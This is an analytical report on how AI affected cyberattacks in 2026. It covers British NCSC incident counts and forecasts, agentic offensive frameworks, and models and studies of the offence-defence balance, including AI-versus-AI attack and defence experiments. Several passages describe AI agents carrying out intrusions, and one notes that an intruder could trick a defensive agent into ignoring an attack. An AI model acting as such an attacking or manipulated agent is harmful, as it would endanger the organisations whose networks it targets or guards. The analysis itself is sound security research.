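Britain's NCSC publishes one of the few national series that separate serious incidents from minor ones. *NCSC annual review* (Constantin, 2026) gives the figures for the year to August 2026, and the NCSC's earlier reviews give those for the two previous years.

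| Year to 31 August | Reports received | Incidents needing NCSC support | Nationally significant incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 1,957 | 430 | 89 |
| 2025 | 1,727 | 429 | 204 |
| 2026 | 1,831 | 337 | 80 |

Reports rose by 6% in the latest year, but incidents that needed support fell by 21% and nationally significant ones by 61%. 2025 seems to have been unusual, so the fall may be mostly a return to normal. The series shows no sign that AI had increased the number of serious attacks on Britain by the summer of 2026.

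This evidence has two important weaknesses. The counts depend on victims noticing attacks and reporting them to the NCSC. In the same year, the NCSC's Early Warning service alerted 8,500 organisations to suspected compromises, more than four times the number of reports the NCSC received. Some of those alerts must have been false alarms, but many real break-ins probably went unreported. The series also ends on 31 August 2026, just before most of the documented AI attacks on companies and governments.

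Figures for attacks on critical infrastructure, such as hospitals, electricity and water, are even less reliable, because news reports disagree about what the NCSC counted. Telecompaper's *NCSC warns hostile states are increasing attacks on critical infrastructure* reports more than 200 incidents in the 12 months to May 2026, about 75% of them linked to hostile states, which is about 12 state-linked incidents a month. Computer Weekly's *Hostile states launched 200 attacks on UK infrastructure in five months* reports 200 state-linked attacks since January, or 40 a month. The lower rate is more plausible, because 40 a month would be 480 a year, and the NCSC helped with only 337 incidents of every kind in the year to August.

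The ways intruders get in have not changed much either. Among large organisations, 88% of incidents began with an attack on an internet-facing application, phishing, the misuse of a valid account or an attack on a remote-access service, according to Constantin. But we can't infer much about AI from this, because an AI agent that breaks into a website falls into the same category as a person who does.

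Intrusion speed has changed far more than incident counts. In the best-known example, the time for hand-offs between criminal groups fell from hours to seconds in the intrusions Mandiant investigated. Better organisation alone can explain that drop, without AI.

### Official warnings during 2026

Officials' warnings grew more urgent over the year, at first because of AI systems' capabilities and only later because of how attackers had used them. The International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, found in February that criminals and state-linked groups were already using general-purpose AI in their operations. It identified no fully autonomous attacks.

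In June the leaders of the Five Eyes cybersecurity agencies (those of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) issued a joint warning, *The AI shift in cyber risk*. They expected AI to transform both attack and defence, and wrote that "the timeline is not years, it is months".

Five months later, officials cited a surge in patches, including more than a thousand for the Linux kernel in one month, as evidence of a transformation in the discovery of flaws (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Experts had not yet observed a corresponding rise in exploitation. The NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, still warned on 3 November of a "real prospect" of an unprecedented rise in incidents in the coming months.

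Linux patches are weak support for that warning because the kernel's maintainers label fixes as security fixes so freely. But the claim that exploitation hadn't risen also needs qualifying, since Google's count of exploited vulnerabilities was running about two-thirds higher in the first eight months of 2026 than in 2025. Attackers were therefore using more flaws, even if nobody could show that they were breaking into more organisations.

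The NCSC changed its own account on 24 November in a blog post titled *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the agency had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, and that organisations in several sectors had reported incidents involving agentic offensive frameworks. ARTEX was the most prominent of these frameworks, and the NCSC named five others.

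This may be consistent with what officials had said three weeks earlier. If attackers make 1,000 attacks a month and the share using AI goes from 5% to 20%, AI-assisted attacks quadruple while the total stays the same. Some of the increase may come from existing attackers changing their tools, as Vapor Panda did. Martin gives no number for the rise, so it could be ten extra incidents or several hundred.

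The NCSC said that none of the weaknesses the attackers exploited were new, and that the tools the agents ran offered nothing a typical attacker couldn't already get. It said the frameworks worked faster than people, searched exhaustively, learned from failures immediately and cost little to run at scale. It attributed the low cost largely to free frameworks combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. AI was therefore mainly saving attackers time and making them more persistent, for example by trying default passwords on every forgotten system a company owns, which few typical attackers would do themselves. The NCSC thought that standard precautions would have prevented nearly everything it had seen.

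A week later, after AISI published the Zero Energy results on 1 December, the NCSC sounded much more alarmed and told organisations to reassess their resilience. That month it also published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, which argues that progress in frontier models changes the risk calculation for every organisation. The two positions can both be right, because the November post describes what attackers were doing with cheap models and free software, while Zero Energy tested what the best closed models could do with their safeguards off. Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only months, so the NCSC had good reason to warn organisations before attackers gained similar capabilities.

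### The NCSC's forecasts to 2028

British intelligence assessors use a fixed vocabulary for probability. "Almost certain" means about 95% or more, "highly likely" 80–90%, "likely" 55–75%, "realistic possibility" 40–50%, "unlikely" 25–35%, "highly unlikely" 10–20%, and "remote chance" 5% or less. In November 2026 the NCSC published *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, an assessment that looks ahead to 2028, alongside its annual review. Its main public judgements from that year, with the ranges that its vocabulary implies, are:

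| Judgement | NCSC's term | Implied probability |
|---|---|---|
| AI will act as a force multiplier | Almost certain | 95% or more |
| AI will increase the speed, scale and efficiency of hostile operations | Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Attackers will use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on UK critical infrastructure by 2028 | Highly likely | 80–90% |
| China, Russia and other states will routinely use AI in cyber operations by 2028 | Highly likely | 80–90% |
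| Attackers will use AI to exploit known flaws in old technology at scale by 2028 | Likely | 55–75% |
| AI will fundamentally change what hostile actors want | Unlikely | 25–35% |

Horne made the judgement about old technology in a June speech, according to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*. It already looks too cautious, because by the end of November the NCSC itself had reported a rise in AI-assisted attacks on familiar weaknesses.

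The NCSC's ransomware forecast is weaker than headlines such as The Straits Times' *UK must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years* (2026) suggest. A single attack on one hospital would fulfil it, however little damage it did. If Britain's critical infrastructure suffered 20 ransomware attacks a year, and each had an independent 5% chance of involving AI-powered malware, the chance of at least one such attack in two years would be 87%, which is "highly likely", even though 95% of the attacks would involve no AI-powered malware.

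The bottom row of the table comes from *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), a chapter of the annual review. In its strict sense, "unlikely" allows up to a one-in-three chance that AI will fundamentally change attackers' goals. That seems far too high, so the NCSC may have meant the word in its everyday sense.

### How the earlier forecasts turned out

In January 2024 the NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat* judged that AI would "almost certainly" increase the volume and impact of attacks over the next two years. The counts above don't show whether it did, since reports to the NCSC fell in the year to August 2025 while nationally significant incidents more than doubled. Incident counts also can't disprove the forecast, because it is about what AI adds, and attacks could fall for other reasons even if AI's contribution grew as predicted.

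The NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, published in May 2025, made more specific judgements, and most have held up. It predicted that AI would improve existing methods instead of creating new ones, which is almost exactly what the NCSC reported 18 months later. It also predicted that most attackers would use or adapt commercial and open models, as the attacker behind the South Korean bank intrusions did, and that AI would almost certainly shorten the time between disclosure and exploitation, which was already down to days. In the PaperCut case, researchers had working exploits within one day.

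Later evidence has most weakened the judgement that fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks were "unlikely" by 2027 and that skilled people would have to stay involved. This evidence comes from the automated exploit system that Google found, the hacker whose unattended agents breached about 100 companies, and GPT-6.2 Astra's results on the Zero Energy test network.

Whether the NCSC's forecast has failed depends on what counts as "advanced". The automated attacks on real companies relied largely on known flaws and poor security. Vapor Panda attacked much harder targets, but a person still supervised its agents. The test network had no defenders. So nobody has publicly documented exactly the event the NCSC thought unlikely. But its reason, that the work would still need skilled people, now looks weak. The NCSC did warn in the same document that "technical surprise is likely".

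It was also partly wrong about how beginners would get these tools. It expected skilled criminals to bypass the safeguards on commercial models and sell the result as a service. Reselling access to models has become a real business, but ARTEX is free, so an attacker doesn't need to buy the framework from a criminal.

### Why the counts are hard to interpret

AI agents are easier to detect than careful human attackers. The NCSC says that current agent frameworks are noisy and therefore easy to detect, although future ones may not be. If agents carry out 20% of attacks, and defenders detect 60% of those but only 30% of manual attacks, agents will account for a third of detected attacks. If developers then make the frameworks quieter, the recorded number of attacks by agents could fall while the real number rises.

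Investigators also find more of what they have learned to look for. By late November, CrowdStrike had published its research on ARTEX and the FBI had warned that both criminals and states were using it. Some of the "marked rise" could therefore be attacks that an investigator in July would have recorded as ordinary scanning. Better recognition is unlikely to explain the whole rise, since the autumn's campaigns against banks and foreign ministries were real and large, but without a count nobody outside the NCSC can say how much it explains.

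Changes in the law also affect the totals. The EU's NIS2 directive requires many more organisations than before to give an early warning of a significant incident within 24 hours, and member countries have put it into force at different times. If the share of incidents that victims report rises from 15% to 20%, a country's official total rises by a third even if the number of incidents stays the same.

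Security companies' figures depend on who their clients are. Mandiant sees the victims who hire it, who can presumably afford to, and CrowdStrike mostly sees networks that run its software. The pump company might never appear in either company's data. Attacks that take few resources should affect businesses like it most, so security companies' data could miss much of the increase. But if a security company starts selling to smaller firms, its figures could rise solely because of the new clients.

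The hardest problem is telling whether an attacker used AI at all. In October 2026, hackers raised the temperature of refrigeration units in French supermarkets, and food thawed. Horne said that these were not AI attacks, according to ABC News' *UK will face AI cyberattacks on critical infrastructure by 2028, official says* (2026). They could easily have been counted as such, because they happened during the autumn's AI campaigns and also affected other European countries. The units ran outdated technology, and their owners had connected them directly to the internet with default passwords.

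The opposite mistake, overlooking AI's role in an attack, is probably more common. Two-thirds of the accounts that Anthropic banned were used to develop malware with Claude, which an attacker can do before touching the victim's network. Investigators who find the finished program usually cannot tell how much of it a model wrote. They can recognise ARTEX, or notice commands arriving faster than anyone could type them, so the NCSC's "marked rise" mostly concerns attacks in which AI carried out the intrusion. A gang that used AI only to prepare its attacks would look like any other gang, though perhaps slightly more productive.

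## Whether cheaper attacks favour attackers or defenders

Attack counts are only an indirect measure of defenders' progress. AI agents also find flaws, draft patches and sort through logs for defenders, so attacks can get much cheaper without succeeding more often. Security scholars discuss this as the offence–defence balance, the cost of a successful attack relative to the cost of preventing or limiting it.

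### What the balance compares

The political scientist Robert Jervis proposed the idea in 1978 to judge how likely states are to go to war, since they have more reason to attack when attacking is easier than defending. A common rule of thumb for land war is that an invader needs three soldiers for every defender, but many officials believe that attackers have the advantage on computer networks.

Writers use the term "offense-defense balance" to mean different things. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), lists uses that refer to spending, damage, political influence and the inconvenience of remembering thirty passwords. These measures can give different results. If a bank spends $10 million a year on security and suffers no damage, it seems to be losing when we compare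 spending but winning when we compare damage. Spending is also very hard to measure, because published estimates of the cost of offensive operations differ by a factor of about a million.

Slayton (2017), in *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?*, compares what each side gains after paying its costs:

attacker's net value = value of attacking − cost of attacking

defender's net value = value of defending − cost of defending

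Suppose a gang expects an attack on the pump company to bring in $50,000 and cost $2,000. The company spends $30,000 on defences that save it an expected $400,000. Defending costs 15 times as much as attacking, but it is still worth it. If AI cuts the cost of the attack a hundredfold, to $20, the gang's net gain rises from $48,000 to $49,980, or about 4%. If the attack had originally cost $49,000, the same hundredfold saving would have raised the gain from $1,000 to about $49,500. Cheaper attacks therefore increase the incentive to attack most where attacking was barely worthwhile before.

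On this definition, each contest between two organisations has its own balance, which depends on their skills and goals, and there is no single balance for cyberspace as a whole. An exploit that works on the pump company may fail against a bank. The attacker's goal matters too, since stealing some data is much easier than covertly damaging a centrifuge. Slayton attributes most of the apparent advantage of offence to attackers' simpler goals and defenders' poor management.

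AI can supply some of the skill that a badly run organisation lacks, but it can't make managers act on what it finds. Slayton's framework also makes it hard to give a general answer, because the result may differ for each pair of opponents. Lohn takes a more practical approach, asking which side AI is likely to help and leaving open which side has the advantage now.

### When both sides invest more

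*How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) found that when attackers and defenders both invest more, the increase favours attackers if investment is low and defenders if it is high. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) attributes this to two features of computer systems. An attacker can use any flaw that the defender hasn't found and fixed, but a system that doesn't change has a finite number of flaws, so a defender who searches hard enough can eventually find them all.

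A hypothetical example shows how these two features interact. The pump company's network has ten weak points, such as forgotten accounts and default passwords, and any one of them would let an intruder in. The company and an attacker search independently, and each finds any given weak point with probability q. The company closes everything it finds before the attacker can use it. A weak point is useful to the attacker only if the attacker finds it and the company misses it, which has probability q(1 − q). The chance that the attacker has at least one way in is

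P = 1 − (1 − q(1 − q))^10

| Chance of finding each weak point (q) | Attacker's chance of a way in, if both sides search equally well | The same, if the company stays at 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.5% | 8.6% |
| 10% | 61% | 61% |
| 50% | 94% | 99.7% |
| 90% | 61% | Over 99.9% |
| 99% | 9.5% | Over 99.9% |

When neither the attacker nor the company searches much for weak points, the attacker usually finds nothing. As both improve, the attacker becomes likely to find something the company missed, and the danger peaks when each finds half of the weak points. Beyond that, the company misses so little that a better attacker gains almost nothing. If AI improves both sides' searches equally, a company that already finds 60% of its weak points becomes safer immediately. A company that finds only 10% becomes less safe at first, and it gets past the peak only if its own searches keep improving.

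Murphy and Stone point out that real systems change. Companies add software and staff, and even a fix can introduce a new flaw. If new weak points appear as fast as the company closes old ones, it may stay in the middle of the table however hard it works.

The example also assumes that each side's discoveries are independent. Lohn imagines a defender's agent that finds a million possible ways to attack and an attacker's weaker agent that finds a thousand. If both draw at random from a huge pool, the attacker will probably have something the defender missed, but not if the stronger agent finds everything the weaker one does. The discoveries seem to overlap considerably, since people using the same AI model tend to find the same way in and duplicate reports of flaws have become more common. A defender who runs the strongest available model first should therefore do better than the table suggests.

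### The case for attackers

An intruder has to get past every defence in the way but can keep trying. Lohn (2025), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, combines these two facts in one formula. If each of n defences fails independently with probability p, the chance that at least one of N attempts gets past all of them is

L = 1 − (1 − p^n)^N

Five attempts against ten defences that each fail 43% of the time have about a 0.1% chance of producing a break-in. Each extra defence lets the company face about 2.3 times as many attempts at the same risk, so 17 more would offset a millionfold increase in attempts. Lohn calls such increases in defences small, but three administrators would struggle to look after 27 of them. The result also depends on AI adding attempts without improving them. If AI raised each defence's failure rate from 43% to 60%, an attempt would be 28 times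 as likely to get past all ten.

Attacks can reach a huge scale without AI. The WannaCry worm spread to an estimated 3 to 16 million computers, although it encrypted the files on only a small fraction of them, according to *Machine Speed is a lie* (2026), a post on the MalwareTech blog of Marcus Hutchins, who stopped the worm. But a worm repeats the same technique, so defences that stop it once will normally stop it every time. AI agents can try something different on each attempt, which is why Lohn treats their attempts as independent.

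Agents may also learn from their failures. In Lohn's model, an attacker who learns to beat a defence can beat it every time until someone notices and repairs it. The attackers' chances then depend heavily on detection. Suppose a company has 15 defences that each take about 20 attempts to beat, and it notices 5% of attempts. Together, 100,000 separate attackers would have less than a 5% chance of a single break-in. By the same formula, if the company noticed only 1% of attempts, one attacker would have about a 6% chance, and 100 attackers would almost certainly produce a break-in. Lohn has since become more worried. CSET's *Anthropic’s AI Attack Threatens the Strategy at the Foundation of Cybersecurity* (2025) summarises an article in which he warned that layered defences could break down against large numbers of adaptive attackers.

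Mistakes also do less harm to attackers than to defenders. David Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, argued in September 2026 that defenders "simply cannot put AI to work in the same way attackers can", according to *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026). An attacker's agent gets a clear signal when an exploit works and loses little if it doesn't. A defender's agent often can't tell whether it has succeeded, and it acts on live systems that people depend on. If it blocks a legitimate connection at the pump company, it may stop the factory just as an intruder would. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed computers on a large scale and grounded airlines. Chismon concludes that a person has to weigh each defensive action and take responsibility for it, which removes much of the speed AI offers.

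Chismon's argument is strong for decisions made during an attack but weaker for work that defenders can do in advance. An agent can test a patch on a copy of the software to check whether the exploit still works and whether anything else has broken. Chismon also accepts that defenders can automate low-risk work, such as summarising threat reports. The NCSC suggests judging each action by its reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. Disconnecting one laptop for an hour is easy to undo, but wiping a server may not be. Attackers also risk something when they fail, since defenders can learn from the attempt and warn others.

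Many organisations don't use even safe, cheap defensive measures. Murphy and Stone distinguish "leading-edge" organisations, which can and do respond to new threats, from "trailing-edge" ones, which depend on old software and assign few people to security. They cite a UK government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, 40% had adopted two-factor login, and 19% had given staff any security training in the past year. The 32% probably understates how many businesses update promptly, since those without a policy may still have automatic updates switched on, but the other two figures measure practice more directly.

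Murphy and Stone think this neglect has been fairly rational while skilled attackers were scarce, especially as breached companies often don't pay for the harm to customers whose data they lose. If AI ends that scarcity, neglect becomes less rational, but companies tend to raise security spending only after an attack. Better defensive agents would not fully answer this argument, because it is about whether defenders will act at all, while Chismon's is about what they can safely do with AI.

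### The case for defenders

A company that writes software can give an AI agent the source code, the design documents and a full test copy, while an outsider often has only the finished program. Intruders who get into a network and want to analyse a gigabyte of the victim's software must either run the analysis on the victim's machines or send the data out, and both could set off an alarm. Defenders can use as much computing power as they can afford without having to hide it.

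This advantage belongs mainly to software makers. The pump company has no source code for most of the products it uses, and anyone can read open-source code. Language models have also made compiled programs easier to analyse, which helps outsiders more than people who already had the source.

Software makers can also get powerful models before attackers do, as they did through Project Glasswing. But a head start of a few months helps only if they fix the flaws and their customers install the patches in that time. Defenders can also lose access to the models. In June 2026 the US government required Anthropic to obtain licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person. Anthropic couldn't quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it disabled both models for everyone. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, businesses and government users in allied countries lost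 access without warning. The shutdown would not have affected an attacker running an open-weight model.

Defenders' control of the network is a more durable advantage. They decide which machines can communicate and what each account may do. They can slow intruders down by locking accounts after several wrong passwords or requiring a person to approve large file transfers. They can also limit the damage by keeping offline backups. If the pump company keeps an offline copy of its files, even a highly skilled remote intruder cannot delete it.

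Many defenders use this control badly. They collect more records than their staff can read, and throw away some that would have been useful. AI agents can read far more of these records, which should especially help organisations that can't pay people to watch a network all night. But a defensive agent with broad permissions is also a worthwhile target, and Lohn notes that AI models have historically become harder to secure as they have become more capable. An intruder who tricked the agent could make it ignore an attack or disconnect the wrong machine.

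Defenders do best when flaws are removed before release, as happened when Google's Big Sleep found one in SQLite. For some software, developers can go further and prove mathematically that certain attacks are impossible. Even a superhuman AI couldn't break such software directly, although it might find that the hardware doesn't behave as the proof assumed. But few programs have such proofs, and old products will remain in use for years.

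Lohn collected nine arguments for each side and concluded that no single answer covers them all. In April 2025, he judged AI too unreliable to work without close supervision, and the Zero Energy results show how quickly that has changed. He also considered what would happen if both sides had expert-level AI. The conventional view is that the best human attackers can get into any target given enough time, which suggests that expert AI attackers often would too. The main exception would be if AI defenders had already removed most of the flaws.

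### Testing both sides

Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, had AI agents attack and defend at the same time. In each of 23 matches, two teams received identical vulnerable machines, and each team had one agent to defend its own machine and another to attack the opponent's. All the agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4, and each match lasted 15 minutes. The defenders had administrator access to their machines, while the attackers had only the target's address.

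| Result | Teams, of 46 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker got into the opponent's machine | 13 | 28.3% |
| Defender patched at least one flaw | 25 | 54.3% |
| Patched a flaw and kept every service fully available | 11 | 23.9% |
| Did both and also kept the opponent out | 7 | 15.2% |

Defenders seem clearly ahead of attackers if a single patch counts as success, and the difference in success rates is statistically significant (p = 0.019). But a defender can patch one flaw and leave another open, or shut down the service it was supposed to protect. The defending agents often changed settings unrelated to the flaw, and lost points when this interrupted a service. The difference was no longer statistically significant when a successful defence also had to keep everything running. Capturing the opponent's files decided only three of the 11 matches that had a winner. Service availability decided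 the other eight, which supports Chismon's point about live systems.

The sample is too small to show the near-parity that Balassone and colleagues see in the stricter results. The attackers' rate was 4.3 percentage points above the rate for defence with full availability, with a 95% confidence interval from 13.6 points below to 22.3 above. The interval is probably too narrow, because both teams in a match faced the same machine, so their results weren't fully independent.

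The definition of success matters even more than the sample size. Attackers failed to get into 33 of the 46 machines, yet only seven teams met the strictest standard for defence. Many of the other teams had no intruder but failed to patch a flaw or keep everything running. A business owner would count a machine that nobody broke into as a good result, even if luck was the only reason.

The short matches also favoured defenders, because a long attack had little time to succeed. People sometimes had to redirect the agents, and the model is now very old. Several of the researchers work for Alias Robotics, which develops the agent software they tested. In *Certifying Ghosts* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2026), the same company reports that its defensive agent contained attacks on a humanoid robot and a robotic lawnmower. It says the same attacks fully compromised both robots when they were undefended. This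 shows that an AI defender can help, but a test of two robots by the defender's own developer is weak evidence about company networks.

A newer study, *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026), compares what attackers and defenders get for their money. The researchers gave models 39 hacking challenges and 31 defensive questions, which required searching a fictional company's logs to work out what had happened in recorded attacks. They limited each attempt to $2.10, then calculated how each model would have scored if they had stopped it at $0.80.

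| Model | Offence, $0.80 limit | Offence, full budget | Defence, $0.80 limit | Defence, full budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 55.6% | 74.4% | 91.3% | 93.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 76.1% | 86.3% | 73.0% | 73.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% | 94.0% | 74.1% | 81.0% |

Kassianik and colleagues conclude that attacks succeed more often as spending rises, while success in defensive investigations depends more on choosing the right searches. An attacking agent can use extra money to recover from false starts, but an investigating agent that has overlooked the important record tends to spend it on more searches that don't help.

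The table only partly supports this. Claude Opus 4.8 had little room to improve on defence, and GPT-5.5 gained more on defence than on offence. DeepSeek V4 Flash provides the best evidence, because it had room to improve on both. Extra spending raised its offensive score by ten points but did not raise its defensive score. In a separate run, doubling its spending limit on defence to $4.20 added only 0.9 points.

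The defensive questions were also public and several years old. Claude Opus 4.8 earned half of the points from the questions alone, without the logs, so it may have learned some of the answers in training. Spending more on a new incident could therefore help more than it did here. The test also covered only one part of defence, investigating a past attack. The models didn't have to stop an intruder or restore a service.

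Refusals affected the offensive results more than the budget did. Claude Fable 5 refused all 117 offensive attempts and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 106, while DeepSeek V4 Flash refused none. After the researchers' account passed one of OpenAI's verification checks, GPT-5.6 Sol's offensive score rose from 9.4% to 87.2%, although other conditions may have changed between the runs. Safeguards therefore make it harder for defenders to test their own networks with the best closed models, while criminals can use a capable model that doesn't refuse. Verification reduces this disadvantage for defenders who know about it and qualify.

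### Who benefits, and when

*Tipping the Scales*, a 2025 report from the Washington think tank CNAS, concludes that AI has historically helped defenders by letting them respond to new threats at scale, but that more autonomous models could give attackers the advantage. The Irregular Warfare Initiative's *AI in Cyber Conflict* expects attackers to gain in the short term and defenders in the long term because of better detection. The two forecasts are compatible. Attackers can use a new model the day they get it, while defenders have to repair or replace systems that people are using.

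The short run lasts longer for some defenders than for others. A large technology company can search its code with a new model within days and send fixes to its customers automatically, so its worst period may last only months. For a factory with 20-year-old control equipment, that period could last until someone replaces the equipment.

Money improves security but doesn't guarantee it. Hackers linked to the Chinese government broke into Microsoft in 2023, and a US government review partly blamed the company's "inadequate" security culture. Murphy and Stone therefore define leading-edge organisations by their willingness to respond to risk as well as their ability to pay. This fits Slayton's emphasis on management and implies that a small, well-run company could be more secure than a much richer one that ignores its own warnings.

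Lohn thinks expert-level AI could help small organisations most. They could protect themselves about as well as the best-defended companies and, with fewer systems to protect, might even become harder targets. This is technically plausible, but someone would still have to give the AI agent access, pay for it and accept the risk that it breaks something, and the pump company's three administrators may be too busy to start.

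Catching up with today's best defenders may not be enough either, because attackers will improve too. In the earlier example, suppose the pump company improves until it finds 90% of its weak points. An attacker who finds half of them has a 40% chance of finding a way in, but one who finds 99% has a 65% chance. Murphy and Stone expect many companies to invest only after attackers have done substantial damage, by which time they will have a higher standard to reach.

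Poorly funded defenders probably have the best chance if someone else does the security work for them. Software suppliers can turn on automatic updates, and cloud companies can watch thousands of customers' systems at once. Britain is also building Cyber Shield, in which AI agents would find and fix weaknesses across government networks and critical infrastructure. Chismon says AI agents aren't yet ready to be relied on for defence, and organisations should keep improving their security in the traditional way while researchers work on making the agents safe.
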